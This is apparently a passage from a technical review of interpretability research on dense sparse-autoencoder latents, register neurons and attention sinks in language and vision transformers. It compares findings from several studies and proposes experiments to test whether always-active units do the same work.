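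At layer 25, 114 latents promoted or suppressed tokens with a particular first letter. Of these, 21 were dense, making up 20% of the layer's dense latents. The part-of-speech test was less precise. Whether a word was "meaningful" predicted many early dense latents with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo et al., 2025), an earlier workshop paper, reported that dense latents align with the main directions of variation. The full study found only one pair that belongs in the principal component class. This pair reconstructs most of the first component, while the other dense latents had little in common with even the top five.

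#### The entropy ablation

The null-space latents provide the most detailed evidence that a dense latent corresponds to something the model computes. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. A few directions in the residual vector's space barely affect any logit. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues took the ten weakest and looked for latents whose encoder vectors lie partly along them. Only 0.4% of the latents at layer 25 qualified, but 75% of those were dense, and these dense ones made up 40% of all dense latents in the layer.

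A direction with almost no direct effect on the logits can still affect the model's confidence. Before the unembedding, RMSNorm divides the vector by its overall size, so extra length in a null-space direction shrinks the vector's other components and moves all the logits closer together. For example, three tokens with logits of 4, 2 and 0 have probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2% after rounding. If extra null-space length doubles the size of the vector, the logits fall to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The ranking stays the same, but the model is less certain, which is measured as higher entropy.

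The researchers held the residual stream constant along the direction of one null-space latent at a time and measured how the entropy changed over 10,000 tokens. Some latents had a much larger effect than 50 random ones, and latent 14325 had by far the largest. Ablating its pair lowered the entropy. Most of the effect disappeared when they froze the RMSNorm factor, which stopped the ablation from changing how much the model shrank the vector. The effect must therefore come mainly through the normalisation.

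Because this works much like mean ablation, the result can't come only from removing a large constant that the model relies on. But the researchers measured entropy, not how well the model predicted the text, so we know that the model's confidence depends on this direction but not how much worse its predictions would be without it. Other null-space latents had almost no effect on entropy, and their function is unclear.

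Even with six classes, the study explains fewer than half of the dense latents.

### How much depends on the autoencoder?

The strongest challenge from 2026 is to the individual latents more than to the signals behind them. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with different random seeds on ten language models. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run. They traced this to massive activations, which put most of the variation between tokens along one direction.

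An SAE can rebuild that direction in many ways. To add 10 units along it, the SAE can use one aligned latent with an activation of 10. It can also use two latents at 45 degrees to either side, with activations of 7.1 each, because their sideways parts cancel. TopK doesn't penalise large activations, so it doesn't favour the first solution as long as enough latents are available.

This makes the damage from removing a latent hard to interpret, because a latent can look important as a result of how the SAE divided up the signal. If an experimenter removes one of the two slanted latents, the other's sideways part remains, and the language model receives a vector it would never have produced. In the four models that Delisle and Tan checked, the part of the latents outside the dominant direction accounted for 88% to 100% of the average damage.

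The problem hardly affects the Gemma models, where 87% to 92% of the most important latents recurred in another run. In the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, two latents closely aligned with the dominant direction recurred in every run. They may well correspond to the pair that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found. The entropy ablation also avoids the problem because it changed the model's own activations instead of removing a latent from an SAE's reconstruction. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much damage removing them caused, not by how often they were active, so the unstable latents they found aren't necessarily dense.

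Their results still show that the number of latents that represent a signal depends on the SAE's training objective as well as on the network. When they added a penalty on large activations to the GPT-2 SAEs, the share of important latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, and the number of latents partly aligned with the dominant direction grew from 65 to 1,307. The language model was the same in both cases.

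### Training methods that suppress dense latents

Smith and colleagues changed the objective to target dense latents directly. They added a term to the JumpReLU penalty that grows with the square of a latent's frequency. If p is the share of tokens on which latent i is active, and p₀ is a scale that the researcher chooses, the penalty has the form

$$\sum_i p_i\left(1+\frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

With p₀ at 10%, the penalty is 3.0 for a latent active on half of all tokens and about 0.53 in total for a hundred latents active on 0.5% each. The ordinary L0 penalty is 0.5 in both cases.

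In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty removed most dense latents and left the frequencies of the others nearly unchanged. Reconstruction became slightly worse at the same average number of active latents, but still compared well with TopK. The new SAEs also tended to score better on automatic interpretability tests when each latent was weighted by its frequency.

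This shows that an SAE can reconstruct well without dense latents, but not that the dense signals are artefacts. A quantity that varies on half of all tokens could be split between ten latents, each active on 5%. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* also objects that dense latents may form a basis for a subspace that the model actually uses all the time. Splitting them could then improve the interpretability scores while making the SAE describe the model less faithfully.

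One could test this by removing the old dense subspace from the activations and training another SAE with the new penalty. If many of the moderately frequent latents then disappeared, they were probably pieces of the old dense ones.

### Does the network need the dense signals?

The subspace-removal experiment changed the SAE's data but left the language model's computation unchanged. It shows that something in layer 25 leads SAEs to learn dense latents. To test whether the model needs it, researchers would have to ablate the same subspace while the model runs, using both zero and mean ablation. They would then compare the drop in prediction accuracy with the drop from ablating other directions that carry as much variation.

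A latent may also be dense even though the underlying signal in the activations is not. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of rare features. If 40 unrelated features are each active on 0.5% of tokens and share part of their direction, a latent that responds to all of them would be active on about 18% of tokens. Removing that latent's direction from the activations would prevent a new SAE from learning it again, just as it would if the network had a single dense signal there.

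The choice of layer also matters, because the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B have more dense latents than the middle ones, and their dense latents span a quite different subspace. Alphabet latents become dense only at the end of the network. The experiment therefore supports the claim for the last layer, but extending it to the context-binding latents would require repeating the experiment in the middle layers.

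Studying one finished model can't show whether training had to produce these signals. Position tracking seems the most likely to be necessary, since it appears in both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B and has an obvious use. The entropy signal is less certain, because a model could also learn to lower its confidence by shrinking the logits directly. To test this, one could train the same architecture several times, give the model a separate way to adjust confidence in some runs, and check whether the null-space latents still appear in those runs.

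## Do other always-active units do the same work as register neurons?

Some of them probably do. The neurons that cause attention sinks in language models closely resemble register neurons, and so does a "null code" that researchers found in several vision networks. Coordinates that are large on every token, as in MAE and DINOv3, can't turn one token into an attention sink by themselves. Sparse autoencoder latents are harder to classify, because researchers haven't yet run the most informative experiments on them.

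### Four tests

The work on register neurons suggests four questions to ask of any other unit:

1. Does it fire at a few tokens in every image, or on most tokens? Jiang and colleagues found that register neurons fire at all the outlier patches and hardly anywhere else.
2. Does it write to the coordinates that hold the massive activations? Register neurons have large output weights in a few shared coordinates.
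3. If you move its activation to another token, does the attention sink move there too? With register neurons it does.
4. Can a constant replace it without loss? In OpenCLIP Base, a fixed key and value in each head made up for the missing register neurons on ImageNet.

The third test matters most, because a unit can pass the first two without causing anything.

The fourth test requires replacing a neuron's activation at the sinks with its average over the sinks alone, which removes only the variation between images. If the neuron fires only at sinks, using its average over all tokens would delete the sinks, much as zeroing it would. Jiang and colleagues ran the test indirectly, by averaging the sink's keys and values instead of the neurons' activations.

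### The null code

In *A sparse null code emerges in deep neural networks*, Robinson, Drenkow and colleagues probably describe the same thing as high-norm tokens. They presented the paper at a 2023 workshop, around the time Darcet and colleagues published their work.

They searched for token vectors in which a few coordinates are far larger than the rest, and measured this using kurtosis. On their scale, kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve and rises as extreme values become more prominent. The invented token from earlier, with one coordinate of 96 and 767 coordinates of about 0.5, would score over 700. A token with a massive activation therefore counts as very "sparse", even if none of its coordinates is zero.

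Robinson and colleagues studied a ViT-Base trained on ImageNet, the CLIP version of that model, a compact transformer that begins with convolutions, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with no attention. In all four, some vectors, mostly in the background, became very sparse at an intermediate depth and stayed in the same places through later layers. The researchers then compared the sparsest vector from each image. The average correlation between vectors from two images was 0.996 in CLIP, over 500 images, and 0.979 in the compact transformer and 0.927 in the ImageNet model, over 24 images. They called the shared pattern a null code because it seemed to mark regions that don't help identify the object.

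In CLIP, the null code passes the first test and probably the second. A small number of MLP neurons have output vectors that closely match the code, while the attention blocks have no such group. These neurons may be register neurons, found two years before anyone used that name, or they may be neurons in the layer where the norms jump that respond to register neurons. Running the register-neuron search on the same CLIP model and comparing the two lists would easily settle this.

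Robinson and colleagues didn't ablate or move anything, so the third and fourth tests remain to be done. The correlation of 0.996 makes a constant plausible but doesn't prove it. Like the nearly constant direction of the giant DINOv2's longest register, the correlation is compatible with some image information, in this case up to about half the length of an ordinary token.

They also propose a different function for the code, which is to mask the background from later blocks. Layer normalisation shrinks a token's other coordinates when a few are very large, so the code could hide a token's content without making the token attract attention. The code could do both, though, and CLIP's query and key weights respond to it more than the value weights do, as we would expect if it also directs attention.

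ConvNeXt helps separate marking background from acting as an attention sink, because it has no attention. Its background code sits mostly in one channel and seems to cover all of the background instead of a few patches. No small group of neurons writes this code. Networks can therefore learn to mark background without needing a sink, and the softmax can't be the reason they do so. But ConvNeXt's code may not be the same phenomenon as CLIP's. Within one layer of CLIP, the vectors form a sparse group and an ordinary group, whereas within one block of ConvNeXt they form a single continuous range.

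### Sink neurons in language models

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found neurons closely related to register neurons while studying texts that repeat one word many times. The first token is usually the attention sink in a language model. In the middle layers of LLaMA2, repeated copies of "the" received about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence. The researchers then found a sparse set of neurons, which they named sink neurons, that produce the first token's high norm. Setting these neurons to zero greatly reduced the norms of the repeated tokens.

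The paper traces the trigger to the first attention layer, which separates the first token from all later ones. The attention formula shows why repetition would interfere with this. A token in a language model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first one can attend only to itself, and each head returns that token's own value v. In a text made up entirely of "the", the hundredth token spreads its attention over 100 tokens, but they all have the same value:

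$$\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}v_j=v\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}=v$$

The hundredth "the" therefore leaves the layer with the same vector as the first, and the sink neurons respond to both. (This works in LLaMA2 because position affects only its queries and keys.)

The timing is also similar to that in ViTs. Sun and colleagues found that the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B appear within a single layer, layer 2, and stay nearly constant until layer 30. In some other models, including Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, they also occur at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of", which carry little meaning of their own, like a patch of plain sky in an image.

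Sink neurons pass the first test. They probably pass the second, because ablating them lowers the norms, and a sink in LLaMA2-7B gets almost all its norm from two coordinates. The ablation shows that they help create the high norms, but moving their activations to an ordinary word would be a stronger test. They may also pass the fourth test, because Sun and colleagues fixed the massive activations at their means without loss, which suggests that the neurons' activations could be fixed too.

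The clearest difference is what makes the neurons fire. In LLaMA2, the main trigger is a token's position at the start of the text, while in a ViT, firing depends on the image and, at least in CLIP Large, on competition between patches.

### Coordinates that are large on every token

MAE Large has one coordinate that is large on every token, number 927, and DINOv3 has a few.

A coordinate like this can't create an attention sink through the keys. If it has the same value on every token, it adds the same vector c to every key, and its effect cancels:

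$$\frac{e^{q_i\cdot(k_j+c)/\sqrt{D_h}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot(k_m+c)/\sqrt{D_h}}}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{D_h}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{D_h}}}$$

A constant in the queries raises the logit of every token whose key matches it, and this effect doesn't cancel. It could therefore strengthen a sink whose key already differs from the other keys, but a coordinate with the same value at every token can't create that difference.

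The DINOv3 training runs also suggest that the large coordinates do different work from register neurons. Adding four registers removed the high-norm patches, but the large coordinates stayed. If they did the same work as register neurons, we would expect their high values to move into the registers. The registers may still have massive activations in the same coordinates, but the appendix doesn't report whether they do.

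The evidence on the fourth test is incomplete. Removing the coordinates from the trained model made little difference, but *DINOv3* doesn't specify which layers they were removed from. The final layer normalisation already learns to shrink these coordinates, so removing them only at the output would change very little, regardless of what they do in earlier layers.

The paper recommends batch normalisation when using features from earlier layers. This subtracts each coordinate's average over many patches and images, then rescales the rest. It removes a constant and keeps the variation, whereas mean ablation replaces each value with its average and so does the opposite. A classifier trained on the features evidently works without the constant, but the network's later layers might still depend on it.

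#### Outlier features in LLaMA2

Language models also have outlier features, which are coordinates that are large on many tokens. Sun and colleagues used an existing definition, under which a coordinate qualifies if it exceeds 6.0 in at least a quarter of layers and on 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these held massive activations, which occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of LLaMA2-7B and coordinates 2100 and 4743 of LLaMA2-13B.

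Outlier features therefore fail the second test. However, we learn little from this about how the two are related, because the result follows almost directly from the definitions. In a text of 4,096 tokens, LLaMA2-7B has massive activations at two tokens, or 0.05%, so a massive coordinate would also have to be large on many other tokens to reach the 6% required of an outlier feature. Some separation is also likely by chance, since 10 coordinates picked at random from the model's 4,096 would miss both massive ones more than 99% of the time.

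### Latents that follow the outliers in CLIP

*Beyond Semantics* comes closest to finding SAE latents that behave like register neurons. The researchers first tested how stable the outliers are. They took two crops of each image, offset diagonally by one patch, so that most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels and differ only in their grid position and surrounding patches.

They then measured how far, in patches, the [CLS] token's attention to outliers had to move to turn one crop's map into the other's. The average was 5.4 for outliers and 2.5 for other patches in CLIP ViT-B/16, and 7.0 and 0.6 in DINOv2 Base. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because attention spread over many patches can change a lot without moving far on average. But a patch's own pixels clearly don't determine whether it becomes an outlier.

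(The DINOv2 Base result comes from the layer before the last and uses a norm cutoff of 100. It is further evidence that this model has outliers before its output.)

The researchers trained SAEs on the last layer of three CLIP models and scored each latent in a similar way. They measured how far its activation moved between the two crops, using the five images that activated it most. In ViT-B/16, 7,247 of the 24,576 latents had an average shift above about 2.6 patches, the threshold for a high score. I will call these "moving latents" and the rest "stable latents".

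The moving latents were much more active at outliers:

| CLIP model | Moving latents, ordinary patches | Moving latents, outliers | Stable latents, ordinary patches | Stable latents, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 1.7 | 83.5 | 31.5 | 10.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 2.7 | 171.6 | 52.4 | 25.4 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 8.9 | 173.7 | 50.9 | 89.3 |

Moving latents pass the first test as a group, but we can't tell from the published figures whether any single latent does. Those figures must be totals over each group, since an outlier in ViT-B/16 activates about 13 latents on average. The same few latents may be active at every outlier, which would make them resemble register neurons. Or different images may activate different latents, so that each is rarely active and only the group is always active.

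If an outlier held only a constant, one latent would be enough to rebuild it, rather than 13. Either the outliers also contain something specific to the image, or the SAE splits the constant between several latents, as Delisle and Tan found in language models.

#### Removing the moving latents

For the second test, the researchers subtracted everything the moving latents contributed to the patch vectors. The outliers largely disappeared from the norm maps for ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. The outliers remained in the 336-pixel model, which makes sense because the stable latents are also very active there. So moving latents probably account for most of the outliers' extra length in two of the three models, though the paper shows this only in example images and doesn't compare individual coordinates.

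The researchers also trained linear classifiers on the average of the remaining patch vectors. ImageNet accuracy, in per cent:

| CLIP model | Unchanged | Without moving latents | Without stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 78.3 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 |

Removing the moving latents never lowered accuracy, including in DINOv2, DeiT-III and SigLIP2 at three sizes each. This seems to conflict with the 15.7-point drop in OpenCLIP Base when Jiang and colleagues zeroed its register neurons. The results probably differ because zeroing register neurons removes the sink while later attention heads still depend on it, whereas the SAE experiment changes vectors from the last layer, or from a chosen layer in some other models, and passes them directly to a classifier. No attention head receives the altered vectors, so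 the experiment doesn't test whether the network depends on the latents.

The small gains also may not mean much. In the 336-pixel model, removing either group raised the score, which suggests that the classifier for the unchanged vectors was poorly tuned. Each score is the best of five runs with random settings.

### Latents from registers in DINOv2 Small

Varma and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the patch tokens with the largest norms and on the registers of DINOv2 Small. These patch tokens may not be true outliers, so the registers are the better place to look for something like register neurons.

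Zeroing the five most active register latents lowered the cosine similarity of the patch vectors to the originals by 48.2%. The same intervention on high-norm patches lowered it by 0.31%, and the paper concludes that registers are far more important than these patches. But zeroing the five least active register latents lowered the similarity by 47.1%, so something other than the choice of latents probably causes the drop.

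The most likely cause is the SAE's reconstruction error. The experiment replaces each register with the SAE's reconstruction, which has a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the real vector. Using reconstructions with no latents zeroed would measure the damage from this error alone, but the results table has no such control. The SAE for the longest patches is about as inaccurate, yet replacing those patches did almost no harm, as we would expect if they weren't attention sinks in this model.

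Varma and colleagues also replaced whole registers with mean values. Replacing one register had almost no effect, but replacing a second as well lowered the similarity by about half. They suggest that the model can do without one of its four registers. This is hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' finding that fixing all four registers of DINOv2 Small to their means at every layer lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.2 points.

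The results may conflict partly because the studies used different measures, since patch vectors can change a lot while classification still works. The studies may also have used different averages. Sun and colleagues gave each register its own mean at each layer. If Varma and colleagues used one mean for all four, a register with massive activations would have lost most of them. The sudden drop would then have happened because they replaced that register, not because the model lost a safety margin. Replacing the registers in a different order would distinguish these explanations.

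They report that once they had disrupted enough registers, the same five SAE latents were the most active in every image, which sounds like always-active units. They take this as a sign of a universal stabilising function. But an SAE that receives the same mean vector for every image has to activate the same latents every time, so the pattern may come from the intervention.

### Subcomponents of weight matrices

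A unit can also be part of a weight matrix. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide each matrix of a small language model into subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

The vector v determines which inputs a subcomponent responds to, and u is the direction it writes to. The method looks for a division in which the model needs as few subcomponents as possible on each input and the others can be removed in any combination. Here "always active" would mean that the model needs a subcomponent on every input. This is a stricter standard than having a large activation, because a neuron can be very active without affecting the output.

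The requirement about combinations would be useful for studying attention sinks. In CLIP Large, masking one massive token early on has little effect because another takes its place. An experimenter who removed the candidates one at a time might therefore conclude that none of them matters. Bushnaq and colleagues search for the combination of removals that does the most damage, so their method should detect a group whose members can replace one another.

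The division might also allow a simpler description of register neurons. If ten neurons in a layer write in nearly the same direction, a single subcomponent could represent them all, with u as the shared direction and v as each neuron's strength. But the model in this study is a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, so sink neurons would be a better comparison for an always-needed subcomponent there.

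### What the tests show so far

| Unit | Where it fires | Writes to massive coordinates? | Moving it moves the sink? | Can a constant replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register neurons (OpenCLIP Base, DINOv2 Large) | At a few patches per image | Probably; large weights in a few shared coordinates | Yes | Yes for the sink's keys and values in OpenCLIP |
| Null code (CLIP) | At some background patches | Probably; a few neurons write the code | Not tested | Not tested |
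| Null code (ConvNeXt) | In background areas | One channel holds most of it | Not applicable, no attention | Not tested |
| Sink neurons (LLaMA2) | At the first token and repeated tokens | Probably; ablation lowers the norms | Not tested | Not tested; it works for the massive activations |
| Coordinate 927 (MAE Large) | On all tokens | No massive activations in this model | Not tested | Not tested |
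| Large coordinates (DINOv3) | On all patches | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested; removal has little effect |
| Outlier features (LLaMA2) | On at least 6% of tokens | No | Not tested | Not tested |
| Moving latents (CLIP) | Mostly at outliers, as a group | Probably, in two of three models | Not tested | Not tested |
| Latents from the longest patches (DINOv2 Small) | Unclear, because the SAE saw only these patches | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested; zeroing five has little effect |
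| Register latents (DINOv2 Small) | Unclear, because the SAE saw only registers | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested; results for whole registers conflict |
| Dense latents (Gemma 2 2B) | On over 10% of tokens | Two align with the dominant direction | Not tested | No for some, which affect the model's confidence |

Only register neurons have passed the third test. Most of the missing results are for the two tests that require changing the network while it runs.

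### Why "always active" is not enough

Units can have the same firing statistics for unrelated reasons. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found SAE latents in early layers that respond to a particular row, column or patch of the grid. A latent for one patch fires once in every image, which makes it at least as regular as a register neuron. But it tracks position, so it fires at the same patch wherever the sky is in the image.

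A unit can also fire at every sink because it responds to the sink. Any neuron in a later layer that takes input from the massive coordinate will do this. Moving such a unit's activation to another token would not move the sink.

A neuron that removes the high norm would be the most misleading case. In DINOv2 Large, the norms of the highest-norm patches drop sharply in the last layer, so something there must write the opposite of what the register neurons wrote. A neuron that did this would fire at every outlier and have large weights in the massive coordinates, so it would pass the first two tests. The researcher would have to check the signs of its weights to distinguish it from a register neuron.

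Whether an SAE latent counts as dense also depends on the size of the dictionary. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) found that 300 to 700 latents were active at each patch of CLIP ViT-B/32, compared with 20 to 50 per token in GPT-2. The paper's SAE for the first layer has 49,152 latents. If 500 are active at each patch, the average latent is active on about 1% of patches. If the dictionary had only 3,072 latents, the average would be about 16%, and a typical latent would count as dense.

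### An experiment that would settle it in one model

OpenCLIP Base would be a good model for this experiment, because its register neurons are known and it loses a lot of accuracy without them. The experiment would compare these neurons with the SAE latents, residual coordinates and other neurons that are active in every image or on most tokens.

1. Train SAEs on the residual stream just before and just after the norms jump, using all patches so that ordinary tokens are included.
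2. Record each unit's activation at sinks and at ordinary patches, and compare the direction it writes with the massive coordinates, keeping the sign.
3. Move each unit's activation to a random patch while the model runs, and measure the norm and the [CLS] attention there. As a control, add a random vector of the same length.
4. Fix each unit at its average for sinks wherever there is a sink, and at its average for ordinary patches elsewhere. Measure accuracy on ImageNet, aircraft types and segmentation.

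To move an SAE latent, researchers shouldn't replace the token with the SAE's reconstruction, which would add the errors that probably spoiled the register experiment in DINOv2 Small. They can change the original vector directly. If the latent has activation f at patch p and writes direction d, the new vector is

$$x'_p=x_p-f_p\,d+\begin{cases}f_{\max}\,d & \text{at the chosen patch}\\ 0 & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

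where f_max is the latent's highest activation in the image. Everything the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in place.

Units that are equally active on all tokens need a different third test. Removing a large coordinate from 195 patches and leaving it on one would create an outlier that the network doesn't normally have. A sink might well form at that patch, but that would only show that the direction can produce one. A better test would be to remove the coordinate from every token and check whether the existing sinks remain.

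A further test of whether two units are part of the same mechanism is to move the register neurons' activations to a test-time register outside the image, then record the other units again at the patches. Latents that only describe the high norms should stop activating at the patches and become active at the register. A unit that stays active at the same patches must be responding to something else. Training a new SAE on the altered model's patches would provide a check. If it still learned the same always-active latents, they couldn't depend on high-norm patches.
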